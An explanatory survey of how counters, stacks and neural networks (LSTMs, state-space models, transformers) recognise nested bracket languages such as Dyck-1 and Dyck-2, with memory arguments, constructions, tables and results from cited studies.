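# Counters, stacks and the reliability of language models on nested structure

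## What a counter can and cannot track

In nested structure, one unit lies wholly inside another, as when brackets contain other brackets in arithmetic or one function call contains another in a program. The units have to end in the reverse of the order in which they began. Computer programs normally manage this with a stack, a memory that holds the open units in order and removes the most recent one first.

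Language models are neural networks that write text by predicting one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. They have no built-in stack, yet they handle nested prose and code well. A network can handle much nested structure by tracking only how many items are open, which takes far less memory than a stack but loses the order in which the items opened. Which method a network uses affects where it will fail. This question arises for the scopes of a program (the stretches in which a name or permission holds), temporary assumptions in a proof, and subtasks in a software agent's plan. Researchers have studied it mostly on strings made only of brackets, because they can state exactly what each kind of memory can do with them.

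### Counting brackets and stacking them

*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) defines the nesting depth at any point in a string as the number of openers so far minus the number of closers. While the string is still correct, this is the number of items open.

A counter is a memory that holds only a number, which goes up and down as items open and close. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (Merrill, 2021) describes the standard formal version, in which the machine can add one to the counter, subtract one, leave it unchanged or reset it to zero at each token, and can test only whether the number is zero. The machine also has a fixed, finite set of internal conditions, called control states, in which it can record facts such as an earlier error. A stack holds the open items themselves. The machine puts each opener on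 top of the stack (a push), and at each closer it takes the top item off (a pop) and compares the two. The top item is therefore always the most recently opened one that is still open.

Dyck-1, named after the mathematician Walther von Dyck, is the set of correctly nested strings with one type of bracket. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a string belongs to Dyck-1 if no prefix has more closing brackets than opening ones and the whole string has equal numbers of both. The string `()(())` meets both conditions. The string `())(()` has three of each bracket but fails because its first three tokens contain one opening bracket and two closing ones. One counter is therefore enough for Dyck-1, provided the machine also checks that the count never falls below zero, since checking only the final count would let it accept `)(`.

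A counter can replace a stack without losing information when all the items on the stack are alike, because only the stack's height can vary. *Tight bounds for the space complexity of nonregular language recognition* (2011) describes a counter machine as a stack machine with a single stack symbol.

Dyck-k allows k types of bracket. A Dyck-k string is either empty, or an opener followed by a Dyck-k string, the closer of the same type, and another Dyck-k string. With two types, the order in which brackets of different types close matters. The natural fix for a counting machine is to add one counter per type, and the table shows how the candidates handle `(())` and `([)]`.

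| String | Token | One counter | One counter per type (round, square) | Stack, top at right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | `(` | 1 | 1, 0 | `(` |
| | `(` | 2 | 2, 0 | `( (` |
| | `)` | 1 | 1, 0 | `(` |
| | `)` | 0: accept | 0, 0: accept | empty: accept |
| `([)]` | `(` | 1 | 1, 0 | `(` |
| | `[` | 2 | 1, 1 | `( [` |
| | `)` | 1 | 0, 1 | top is `[`: reject |
| | `]` | 0: accept | 0, 0: accept | |

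The second string is a crossed string, meaning that each type of bracket balances on its own but the brackets do not nest. Neither counter drops below zero and both end at zero, so the two-counter machine wrongly accepts it. The machine correctly recognizes a larger set of strings than Dyck-2. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) call this larger set Shuffle-2 in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, and they give `([)]` as an example of a member.

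### How much memory order takes

Using the two counters more cleverly would not help, because they have too few possible settings. Suppose a string begins with 20 openers, each round or square. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 such beginnings, and each leaves a different stack that requires a different sequence of closers. If a machine reaches the same internal setting after two of these beginnings, it will treat every continuation of them alike. It will then accept the closers that complete one beginning when they follow the other, even though at least one closer has the wrong type there. A correct machine therefore needs at least 1,048,576 distinguishable settings after 20 tokens.

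After 20 opening brackets, two counters that change by at most one per token each hold a value between −20 and 20. That is 41 possible values each, so there are at most 41² = 1,681 combinations per control state. With one counter for round brackets and one for square, only 21 combinations are possible, from 20 round and none square to none round and 20 square. The combination of ten round and ten square brackets alone corresponds to 184,756 different stacks.

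Adding control states or counters helps only up to a certain length. At 20 openers, 624 control states would make up the shortfall, but at 40 openers it would take about 168 million. With ten counters and a single control state, the stacks outnumber the settings from 72 openers on. The number of settings of a fixed set of counters grows as a power of the length, while the number of stacks doubles with every opener. Merrill concludes from this that counter machines cannot recognize Dyck-k for any k of two or more.

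The claim that a counter cannot track order applies to counters that move by small fixed amounts, once per token. Merrill (2020), in *On the Linguistic Capacity of Real-Time Counter Automata*, recalls an old result that two counters with unlimited time can compute anything a computer can. This is possible because a number can encode a stack. If we write round brackets as 0 and square brackets as 1, and put a 1 in front, we can read the row of digits as a binary number. Pushing an item then means doubling the number and adding the new digit. At depth 20 the number is already above a million, so a counter that moves in steps of one would need more than a million moves to double it. A network whose internal values had unlimited precision would avoid this problem. Hewitt and colleagues cite a proof by Korsky and Berwick in which such a network pushes by halving a value and pops by doubling it.

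### What a depth limit changes

Bounded-depth Dyck is Dyck-k restricted to strings whose nesting depth never exceeds a fixed limit. The limit allows only finitely many stacks, so a machine with one control state for each needs no unbounded memory. For one bracket type, a short pattern describes the whole language. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) gives (ab)\* for depth one and (a(ab)\*b)\* for depth two, where a is the opener, b is the closer and the star means "any number of repetitions".

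With two bracket types and a depth limit of three, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stacks, counting the empty one. With a limit of 20 there are 2,097,151, which is still finite but requires a lot of control states. Storing the stack as a list is more efficient because each further item adds only a fixed number of bits. Hewitt and colleagues compare the two approaches for a network with 100,000 bracket types, about the size of a vocabulary, and a limit of three. Using one internal unit per possible stack would take about 10^15 units (their own, looser formula gives 10^20), while storing the stack slot by slot takes 150. They also prove that no method that must carry everything forward in its own memory can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The limit of three comes from human language, where clauses are rarely embedded in the middle of other clauses more than three levels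 deep.

Even with a depth limit, counting is not enough, because the task requires some record of order. The limit only caps the size of that record. The crossed string never goes beyond depth two, yet two counters without help from control states still accept it.

### State and attention

Where a neural network can put such a record depends on its design. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward a state, a list of numbers of fixed length. At each step it computes the new state from the old state and the current token, and after that the token is gone. Anything about the earlier text that will matter later has to sit in the state, so the memory argument applies to it directly: d numbers of p bits each have 2^(dp) settings, and these must be enough to tell all the possible stacks apart. (One widespread kind of recurrent network, the LSTM, can use parts of its state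 as counters.)

A transformer, the design behind current language models, keeps a separate list of numbers for every token in the text. In a language model, the attention mechanism lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions. It computes a score for each of these tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to sum information from the tokens' lists.

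When all the scores are equal, attention is uniform and returns a plain average. If every opener contributes +1 and every closer −1, the average at position i is the depth divided by i. After `(()` it is 1/3. Bhattamishra and colleagues observe that a transformer starts its computation afresh at each step and so cannot directly maintain a counter. They instead use these averages to build their recognizer for Dyck-1 and its shuffles. Dividing by i does not interfere with recognizing Dyck-1, which requires only the sign of the depth and whether it is zero. To recover the depth itself, a network must undo the division. If only the token at the start of the text carries a 1, the average of these values is 1/i. *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* (2024) proves that such a start token, together with restricting attention to earlier text, lets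 a transformer compute both position and depth.

If one score is far above the rest, attention returns the content of a single token, which is called a lookup. Formal accounts of transformers differ on the distinction between averaging and lookup. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares seven of these accounts, including a programming language for transformers that can move information between positions only by counting.

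### Counter, lookup and stored stack

A network that handles brackets may thus be doing one of three quite different things.

It may have a counter alone, or one per bracket type. It then has the depth and nothing about the order.

The model may store a stack, keeping the open items and their order in its internal numbers. Hewitt and colleagues' construction for recurrent networks does this with a fixed number of slots that the network writes to and reads from.

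Or it may use a counter that addresses a lookup in the earlier text. Here the network stores no list of open items. It computes the depth at each token, and when it needs the top of the stack it searches the text for the latest opener whose depth equals the current depth. Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, proved that a transformer with two layers can do this for bounded-depth Dyck. Take the beginning `([]([]`:

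| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | `(` | `[` | `]` | `(` | `[` | `]` |
| Depth after it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The current depth is 2. Two openers have depth 2, the square one at position 2 and the round one at position 4. The later one is round, so the next closer must be `)`, as it would be with a stack. When that closer arrives, the network lowers the depth to 1, which works like popping a stack, and the same search then finds the round opener at position 1.

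The rule works in general. Suppose the latest opener at the current depth d had already closed. The depth would then have fallen to d − 1, and it could have returned to d only through a later opener at depth d, which is a contradiction. So the latest opener at depth d is still open. Anything opened inside it went deeper than d and must have closed, because the depth is now d. The latest opener at depth d is therefore the top of the stack. The rule also gives the right verdict on the crossed string. After `([` the depth is 2 and the latest opener at depth 2 is square, so the `)` that follows does not match.

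The lookup can replace a stack because the earlier text already contains the openers in order, and the model needs only a pointer to the right one. This requires that the model can still read the earlier text. A recurrent network cannot use the method because it cannot go back to tokens it has already read. A transformer can, up to the length of text it accepts, and that text may include its own output, such as a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that some models produce before they answer. The count must also be exact. If the depth is off by one, the lookup returns a real opener from the text, but not the right one.

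All three mechanisms give the same answers on Dyck-1, so success there doesn't show which one a model uses. Crossed strings distinguish the counter from the other two. Distinguishing a lookup from a stored stack usually requires finding which internal parts of the network the output depends on.

The "stacks" described by Singh (2026) in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* are counters in the sense used here, because each holds one type of bracket and the order between types never matters in a shuffle. Singh trained small transformers on shuffles of two to eight Dyck-1 strings, then trained a probe, a simple model that reads a quantity out of a network's internal activations, to recover the "stack depth" of each bracket type. When Singh erased the main direction the probe relied on from the final activations, the share of strings the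 network predicted without error fell to nearly zero. Erasing random directions changed nothing. This is a causal intervention, a change to an internal part of a network to see whether its output depends on that part, and it is good evidence that the output layer uses the depths.

### What brackets stand for and what they leave out

Brackets get this attention because Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved that every context-free language can be obtained from some Dyck-k by keeping only the strings that fit a finite-state pattern and then relabelling or deleting symbols. Context-free languages are the standard formal model of syntax in code and much of natural language. Two bracket types are enough if the relabelling may also run in reverse, as *A toolbox for left-orders of low complexity* (2025) notes. Brackets can also encode the record of a backtracking search. *A Measure-Theoretic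 Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) uses an opener of type c for a step down to the c-th branch and the matching closer for the retreat from it.

Dyck languages still leave out much of natural language, including ambiguity. A Dyck string has exactly one correct analysis, but sentences often have several, or at first seem to have a different one from the correct one ("The old man the boat"). *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (Jerad, Svete and colleagues, 2026) shows how transformers can recognize every context-free language if they repeat some of their layers more often as the input grows and have blank tokens for working space. For an input of length N, the general construction uses on the order of N^6 blank tokens, but only about N^3 when every string has a single analysis. For a hundred tokens, ignoring constants, that is a trillion blank tokens compared with a million.

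Some dependencies do not nest. In Swiss German, certain nouns and their verbs come in the same order, so the pairs cross as they do in `([)]`. Although a stack is better than counters for tracking nesting, counters can handle some patterns that a stack cannot, such as a number of a's followed by equally many b's and equally many c's. Two counters can check this pattern, one comparing a's with b's and the other b's with c's. A stack uses up its record of the a's in matching the b's, so it has nothing left to compare with the c's.

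Dyck strings also have no values to compute, unlike logical expressions written with the operator first, such as AND OR 1 1 0. One counter can check the form of these expressions. It adds one for each operator, subtracts one for each digit, and accepts if the total first reaches −1 at the last symbol. AND OR 1 1 0 and OR AND 1 1 0 both pass, with identical counts throughout, but the first evaluates to 0 and the second to 1. Merrill proved that no counter machine working at one step per token can evaluate such expressions in general. The proof again uses the memory argument, because a run of p operators can represent at least 2^p different functions, and k counters have only on the order of p^k settings to distinguish them.

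## Recurrent networks that count brackets

Researchers found counting in trained networks before they turned to brackets. During the 1990s several groups trained simple recurrent networks on strings such as `aaabbb`, which have a run of a's and then the same number of b's, but most of these networks failed on strings much longer than those in training. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes how Felix Gers and Jürgen Schmidhuber got much better results on such patterns in 2001 with the LSTM (long short-term memory). In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav showed that an LSTM can in theory work as a counter machine, and found values inside their trained LSTMs that behaved like counters.

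The count in `aaabbb` rises and then falls, but in a bracket string it can change direction any number of times. In 2018, it was still an open question whether LSTMs could learn to track such a count.

### One number that goes up and down

Each unit of an LSTM carries a number c from token to token and updates it by the rule

new c = f × old c + i × g

Here the forget gate f and the input gate i lie between 0 and 1, and the candidate g lies between −1 and 1. The network computes all three from the current token and its previous output. To count brackets, it must hold f and i at 1 and set g to +1 for an opener and −1 for a closer. On `(()`, the count then goes 1, 2, 1.

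A simple recurrent network squeezes its whole state into a fixed range at every step, so unlike an LSTM, it has no value that can keep growing with the count. The GRU (gated recurrent unit), a simpler variant of the LSTM, takes a weighted average of its old state and a new value, so it cannot keep adding and subtracting the same amount as the count grows.

Suzgun and colleagues trained all three kinds of network on 10,000 distinct Dyck-1 strings of 2 to 50 tokens. After each token, the network had to output the set of tokens that could come next. An opener is always allowed, so the network only had to work out whether a closer was allowed too, which is the case when the depth is above zero. A string counted as correct only if every answer was right. One test set had 5,000 new strings of the same lengths, and another had 5,000 strings of 52 to 100 tokens. The table gives the median accuracy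 over ten training runs, in percent, for Dyck-1 and three other languages.

| Language | Test lengths | Simple RNN | GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | 2–50 | 41.89 | 100 | 100 |
| | 52–100 | 7.19 | 84.38 | 100 |
| Shuffle-2 | 2–50 | 55.37 | 99.93 | 100 |
| | 52–100 | 2.75 | 93.12 | 99.35 |
| Shuffle-6 | 2–50 | 41.38 | 99.81 | 100 |
| | 52–100 | 0.15 | 85.14 | 98.14 |
| Dyck-2 | 2–50 | 12.21 | 25.08 | 31.29 |
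| | 52–100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The ten LSTMs had three hidden units each. On the longer Dyck-1 strings, nine made no mistakes and the tenth got one string wrong. Suzgun and colleagues then trained an LSTM with a single hidden unit, which also learned Dyck-1. The unit's value went up at each opening bracket and down at each closing bracket.

The conclusion that LSTMs can count without limit turned out to be too strong. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained ten single-unit LSTMs in the same way and then tested them on 100 strings of 1,000 tokens. None of the ten got any string right. On average, the LSTMs made their first mistake near token 917, and GRUs made theirs near token 473.

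The likely cause is that the gates leak. A gate reaches 1 only when its input is very large, and El-Naggar and colleagues found few trained networks in which this happened. Suppose the forget gate is 0.999 and everything else is exact. On strings of up to 50 tokens, c is always below 0 when every bracket has closed and at least 0.39 when one is open, so c still distinguishes the two cases. After 500 openers, though, c is about 394 instead of 500, and it falls below 0 at the 332nd closer, with 168 brackets still open. When El-Naggar and colleagues ran their LSTMs on 500 openers followed by 500 closers, most of them also failed, but only shortly before the end.

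They also tried a simple recurrent unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged (a ReLU) and has no gates to leak. One such network was the only model to get any of the 1,000-token strings right, with 4% correct. Most of the other ReLU networks counted worse than the LSTMs, because training seldom made the steps up and down exactly equal in size.

### Several counters, and where they fail

Suzgun and colleagues introduced the shuffle languages to test whether a network could run several counters at once. Shuffle-2, where the two bracket types need not nest inside each other, requires two counters, and Shuffle-6 requires six. The LSTMs did almost as well on these as on Dyck-1. In one network trained on Shuffle-6, six of the eight units each closely followed the depth of one bracket type. This evidence comes from plots of the cell values, without intervention on them. For Shuffle-2, two units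 were enough.

On Dyck-2, the best of the ten LSTMs reached 48.24% on the shorter strings and 1.46% on the longer ones. The comparison with Shuffle-2 is unusually well controlled, because Suzgun and colleagues used networks with four units for both tasks, drew both sets of strings from the same Dyck-2 grammar, and changed only the correct answers. After `([`, the Shuffle-2 answer allows both `)` and `]`, while the Dyck-2 answer allows only `]`. The Dyck-2 strings were therefore neither longer nor more deeply nested, but the networks also had to track which open bracket came last.

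An easier test can hide this failure. In 2018 Natalia Skachkova and colleagues tested whether recurrent networks could predict the final closing bracket of a Dyck-2 string, and their LSTMs and GRUs were almost always right. But only one bracket is still open at that point, so a network can get the answer by keeping one count per bracket type and choosing the type whose count is not zero. *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (2019), a follow-up that gave the networks an external memory, makes this objection.

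Methods other than ordinary training also seem to find counters more easily than stacks. The method in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) searches for networks that are accurate and short to describe. It found counters by itself, but the researchers designed a stack network by hand for Dyck-2.

### A stack held in the gates

Despite the Dyck-2 failures, a recurrent network can hold a stack up to any fixed depth m, as Hewitt and colleagues proved in 2020. Their LSTM construction divides the cell's numbers into m slots and stores the bottom of the stack in the first.

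When the network reads an opening bracket, the input gate opens only for the first free slot and the forget gate stays at 1 for every slot, so the cell adds the new bracket and keeps the others. When it reads a closing bracket, the forget gate drops to 0 for the last filled slot, which erases it. The output gate passes only the last filled slot to the rest of the network, which is enough to predict the right closing bracket and to find the place for the next push or pop. After `([`, slot 1 holds a round bracket and slot 2 a square one, so the network allows `]` and rules out `)`.

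Identifying one of k bracket types takes b bits, where b is log₂ k rounded up, and the construction uses 3b − 1 units per slot. It needs the extra units because the output layer can only add up weighted values. If a slot held just the code 11, a check for the code 01 would find its single 1 in place and wrongly succeed. Storing the inverted code alongside prevents this, and the remaining b − 1 units adjust the threshold. With a depth limit of m, the whole stack takes m(3b − 1) units, a number that grows linearly with m but only logarithmically with k. A simple recurrent network needs twice as many. It has no gates, so it computes the stack after a push and the stack after a pop side by side, then blanks the one that doesn't match the current token.

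For two bracket types the formula gives 2m units, so the four-unit LSTMs that failed on Dyck-2 would have had room for only two levels under this scheme. Although four units could in principle hold more, since each stores a number with many bits, the failure of these small LSTMs is weak evidence about larger networks.

Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the size their formula prescribes, with 2 to 128 bracket types and depth limits of 3 and 5, and tested them on strings up to twice the maximum training length. After 20 million tokens of training, the average probability that the LSTMs gave to the correct closer was within 0.0001 of perfect in every setting. With 128 types there are about 34 billion different stacks of depth five, and training can have covered at most a tiny fraction of them. The networks therefore cannot have memorized each stack separately and must have learned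 something that carries over from one stack to another. Accuracy cannot show whether they learned the slot scheme from the proof.

### Depth as an address

State-space models are a newer family of recurrent networks, of which Mamba is the best known. Each layer updates its state by

new h = A × old h + B

multiplying number by number. The difference from an LSTM is that A and B depend only on the layer's current input, never on its own state, which lets the model process a whole text in parallel during training. It also rules out the LSTM stack above, at least within one layer, because there the gates have to look at the stack to find its top.

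Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, avoided this problem by using two layers. The first layer keeps A at 1 and sets B to +1 for an opener and −1 for a closer, so its state is the nesting depth. It passes the depth and the bracket to the second layer.

The second layer has one slot for each level up to the depth limit. When a bracket arrives at level 2, the layer sets slot 2's A to 0 and its B to the bracket's code, which overwrites the slot's contents. For all other slots it sets A to 1 and B to 0, which leaves them unchanged. A closer goes to the same level as its matching opener, which is the depth just before the closer, or one more than the depth after it. For the prefix `([]([]`, the slots fill as follows.

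| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | `(` | `[` | `]` | `(` | `[` | `]` |
| Depth after it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Level | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Slot 1 | `(` | `(` | `(` | `(` | `(` | `(` |
| Slot 2 | – | `[` | `]` | `(` | `(` | `(` |
| Slot 3 | – | – | – | – | `[` | `]` |

To predict the next closer, the model finds the deepest slot that contains an opener. After position 6 this is slot 2, which holds a round bracket, so the closer must be `)`. When that closer arrives, it overwrites slot 2, and slot 1 becomes the deepest slot with an opener. Any opener in a slot is still unclosed, because its closer would have overwritten it.

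The number of units grows with the depth limit times the logarithm of the number of bracket types, as in the LSTM stack, so it is also optimal up to a constant factor. Sarrof and colleagues describe the method as a shortcut that does without a stack, and its mechanism never pushes or pops. But the slots down to the current depth hold exactly the open brackets in order, as a stack would. The method finds the top by counting, and it still needs separate memory for the bracket types.

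Two-layer Mamba models can learn the task. Sarrof and colleagues trained them on strings of up to 700 tokens, with eight bracket types and a depth limit of ten, and the models were almost perfect on strings of 700 to 1,400 tokens. The depth limit probably helps. On languages whose counters can grow without bound, Mamba was perfect at the training lengths of up to 50 tokens but did worse than transformers on strings of 51 to 100 tokens.

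Sarrof and colleagues leave open whether trained models use the two-layer construction, and nobody has yet shown that they do. The nearest evidence comes from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026). Jiang trained small Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTM, GRU and transformer models to report the depth of Dyck-2 strings, and probes could read the depth from the activations of all of them. Jiang then removed the 32 of a layer's 128 directions that carried the most readable information about depth. Mamba lost 56% of its accuracy above chance and Mamba-2 lost 67%. Removing 32 random directions instead reduced Mamba's accuracy above chance by 3% and Mamba-2's by 1%.

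These models depend on an internal record of depth, but Jiang trained them to output depth. The prefixes `([` and `[(` have the same depth and therefore the same correct answer, so the experiment does not test the second layer of the construction. To test that layer, one could train a model to predict closing brackets, change the depth signal between the layers, and check whether the model then closes the bracket stored at the altered level.

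Jiang's main point is that removing only the single direction a probe uses leaves the depth fully readable to a new probe, so a drop in accuracy after such a removal does not prove that the model needs the depth. The same objection applies to Singh's erasure of one direction in transformers trained on shuffles.

### Stacks and brackets across 24 architectures

In *Tasklets* (November 2026), Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues compared 24 architectures on 16 small tasks, each with 100,000 training examples and 3,000 test examples. The models had roughly 150,000 to 200,000 parameters and included LSTMs, GRUs, state-space models, transformers and hybrids.

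In the stack task, the model reads a list of 100 tokens with instructions to push and pop numbers, and must output each number it pops. After pushes of 8, 3 and 6, the first pop returns 6. The task requires more than counting, but most architectures did well. A second version uses 113 tokens and four independent stacks, so the model must track the order of numbers in each stack separately. Results on this version varied more between architectures.

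In the Dyck task, the model reads 128 tokens and judges whether the brackets are balanced and correctly nested. Some of the strings are incorrect, unlike those in the 2019 study. Most architectures learned this task too. But if the data resemble the published examples, which contain only round brackets, the task needs only one counter, and the models' success is little evidence that they can emulate a stack.

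The stack results are better evidence that small models of many designs can keep track of order, within limits. Zuhri and colleagues score the models by the share of individual answers that are correct and count a task as solved at 90%, so a model can pass while getting one pop in ten wrong. The test strings also have the same format and length as the training strings, so a slow drift like the one in the single-unit LSTMs would not show up.

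Nearly all the architectures struggled with another task, in which the model reads 124 tokens and must output exactly how often each of four tokens occurred. Dyck-1 is less demanding because a network only has to distinguish zero from more than zero, which it can do even if its count is slightly off.

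## Seven theories of transformers tested on brackets

Unlike an LSTM, a transformer has to recompute any count at each position by attending to the earlier text. Formal theories of transformers differ on how well this lets a model handle nested brackets, and in October 2026 Altabaa and colleagues tested seven of these theories. One of them, C-RASP, describes a transformer as a device that can only count.

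### A language that can only count

*Counting Like Transformers* (Yang and Chiang, 2024) introduced C-RASP, a small programming language. A C-RASP program computes whole numbers and true-or-false values at every position in a string. Most of its operations combine values at the same position, by adding, subtracting or comparing numbers, or by joining true-or-false values with "and" and "not". Only one operation uses information from other positions. It counts the positions so far at which a given true-or-false value is true. The program accepts the string if its last line is true at the last position.

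The program for Dyck-1 has seven lines. The table shows it running on `())(`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not correctly nested.

| Line | Value | `(` | `)` | `)` | `(` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Openers so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Closers so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Is line 1 smaller than line 2? | no | no | yes | no |
| 4 | Positions so far with "yes" in line 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
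| 5 | Is line 4 zero? | yes | yes | no | no |
| 6 | Are lines 1 and 2 equal? | no | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | Are lines 5 and 6 both "yes"? | no | yes | no | no |

The prefix `()` is a correct string, and line 7 is true there. The third token is a closer with no opener left to match, and line 3 detects this. At the fourth token the totals are equal again, but line 4 still counts the earlier violation, so the program rejects the string. Line 4 counts the results of other counts, so a transformer needs a second attention layer to compute it.

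### Averages in place of counts

Yang and Chiang proved that every C-RASP program compiles into a standard transformer with a start token and no position encoding (no added information about where each token stands). Each count becomes a uniform attention head, which at position i returns the count divided by i + 1, because the average includes the start token. Line 3 compares two fractions with the same denominator, so the network does not need to recover either count.

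The length of the sequence does not affect which average is larger, but one open bracket makes a difference of only 1/(i + 1) between them, which shrinks as the sequence grows. After five openers and four closers, the averages are 0.5 and 0.4, a gap of 0.1. After 200 openers and 199 closers, they are 0.5 and 0.4975, a gap of 0.0025. A network that rounded to two decimal places would get 0.50 for both of these last two averages.

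Yang and Chiang deal with this in two steps. A feed-forward layer, which works on each token separately, turns the result of every comparison into either +0.5/(i + 1) or −0.5/(i + 1). These numbers are still tiny, but now all the same size. Layer normalization, a standard step that rescales each token's numbers to a common spread, then turns them into +1 and −1. This works at any length in exact arithmetic, but a real network computes with rounded numbers, and training has to produce weights with a similar effect.

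### One count for each level and type

C-RASP can also handle two bracket types if the depth has a limit. Altabaa and colleagues prove this with a program that first computes the depth after each token, as openers minus closers. It then gives each bracket a level so that matching brackets share a level, as in the state-space construction by Sarrof and colleagues. For each combination of level and type, the program counts the openers and closers so far. It rejects the string if the depth ever goes below zero or above the limit, if the final depth is not zero, or if some type ever has more closers than openers at the same level.

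In the crossed string `([)]`, the round closer comes when the depth is 2, so its level is 2. The only opener at level 2 is square. Level 2 therefore has one round closer and no round opener, so the program rejects the string.

The check catches every mismatch. At any given level, a second bracket can open only after the first has closed, so openers and closers alternate. Pairs that matched earlier add equally to the openers and closers of their type, so the first closer of the wrong type makes the closers of that type outnumber its openers.

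With two types and a limit of four, the program needs 16 of these counts, which together determine the entire stack. If a round bracket is open at level 3, the round openers at that level outnumber the round closers by one. Otherwise the counts are equal. So the program does record order, by keeping separate counts for each level.

Without a depth limit, C-RASP fails on Dyck-2 for the same reason as counter machines. Only the counts carry information from the first half of a string to the second, and a fixed number of counts can't take enough different values to distinguish all the possible stacks. Yang and Chiang suspected in 2024 that C-RASP couldn't handle Dyck-2. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) established the limit on communication that the proof uses.

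### Finding an opener by its depth

A transformer can also use the lookup of Yao and colleagues, which finds the latest opener at the current depth. To see how an attention head can pick out that opener, take the beginning `[()]([]`:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | `[` | `(` | `)` | `]` | `(` | `[` | `]` |
| Depth after it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

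Two opening brackets have the current depth of 1: the square one at position 1 and the round one at position 5. Only the round one is still open. A head that matched on depth alone would give them equal weight and return a mixture of round and square, so the head also has to give more weight to the later one.

A simple score does both jobs. For an opener at position j, in a text of length L, take

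score = −(depth of opener − current depth)² + j/(L + 1)

and give closers a very low score. An opener at the wrong depth loses at least 1, and the position term, which is always below 1, cannot make up for that. Among openers at the right depth, the latest one wins. Attention can compute the square because it multiplies out into products of the two tokens' numbers, plus a term that is the same for every opener and so has no effect on the weights. In the example, the openers at positions 1, 2, 5 and 6 score 0.125, −0.75, 0.625 and −0.25. If the network multiplies these scores by ten before turning them into weights, the round opener at position 5 gets 99% of the weight.

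Long texts are a problem here too. In a text of 1,000 tokens, two such openers four positions apart differ in score by only 0.004. Multiplying the scores by ten still splits the weight about 51 to 49, so the multiplier has to grow with the length of the text. A fixed penalty for each token of distance would avoid this, but an opener at the right depth would then score below a nearer one at the wrong depth if it were far enough back.

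C-RASP has no equivalent of this search, because its attention weights do not depend on the current token. Altabaa and colleagues call the missing ability content-dependent attention and prove that a program without it can need far more numbers to do the same task. In their task, the model reads a list of 2^m keys, each with a value of +1 or −1, and is then given one of the keys and has to return its value. A single attention head can do this with m + 2 numbers per token. A C-RASP program needs at least 2^m/log₂(2^m + 1) counts, because it computes them before the key is given, so they have to preserve every value. For m = 20, the attention head needs 22 numbers per token and the program needs more than 52,000 counts.

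### What the theories predict

The seven theories simplify transformers in different ways. BAPO stands for bounded attention prefix oracle and MPC for massively parallel computation. AC⁰ and TC⁰ are standard classes of circuits. The table gives each theory's prediction for the four Dyck tasks.

| Theory | Simplified picture | Bounded Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 | Unbounded Dyck-1 | Unbounded Dyck-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
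| Star-free | Each attention head reads exactly one token | easy | hard | hard |
| AC⁰ | Circuits of fixed depth with "and", "or" and "not" gates | easy | hard | hard |
| BAPO | Only a fixed number of bits and tokens pass from earlier text to later text | easy | hard | hard |
| C-RASP | Uniform attention counts tokens | easy | easy | hard |
| TC⁰ | AC⁰ circuits with extra gates that test whether a sum passes a threshold | easy | easy | easy |
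| MPC | Machines exchange limited messages in a fixed number of rounds | easy | easy | easy |
| Sensitivity | Training fails if small changes to the input often change the answer | none | none | none |

The first three theories do not allow a count that can grow without limit, so they predict that even unbounded Dyck-1 is hard. The "easy" predictions of TC⁰ and MPC are weak. TC⁰ is only an upper bound on transformers, so its "easy" means that the theory does not rule the task out. MPC lets each machine do unlimited computation between messages, which a transformer layer cannot do. The sensitivity theory covers only functions of random bits, so it makes no prediction about brackets.

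### Training and testing at the same size

The theories are about recognizing correct strings, but Altabaa and colleagues tested prediction. A recognition test needs incorrect strings, and it is hard to choose ones that a model can't detect by a shortcut. The prediction test uses only correct strings. As in the test by Suzgun and colleagues, the model must predict the exact set of possible next tokens at all 2n + 1 steps of a string of n bracket pairs. A model that always predicts these sets correctly can also recognize correct strings, by checking that each token is in the set predicted just before it.

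The first experiment used transformers with four layers, 256 numbers per token and rotary position encoding, a common scheme based on the distance between tokens. Each run trained and tested a model on strings of a single size, from 8 to 256 pairs. The training sets ranged from 256 to 65,536 strings, with five random seeds for each. A size counted as solved if at least one run got 90% of 8,192 new strings entirely right.

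With a depth limit of four, the models solved both Dyck-1 and Dyck-2 at every size. Without a limit, they solved both only up to 64 pairs. Length alone therefore did not cause the failures. In the unbounded tasks, depth grows with length, and a random correct string typically reaches a depth of about 13 with 64 pairs and about 27 with 256.

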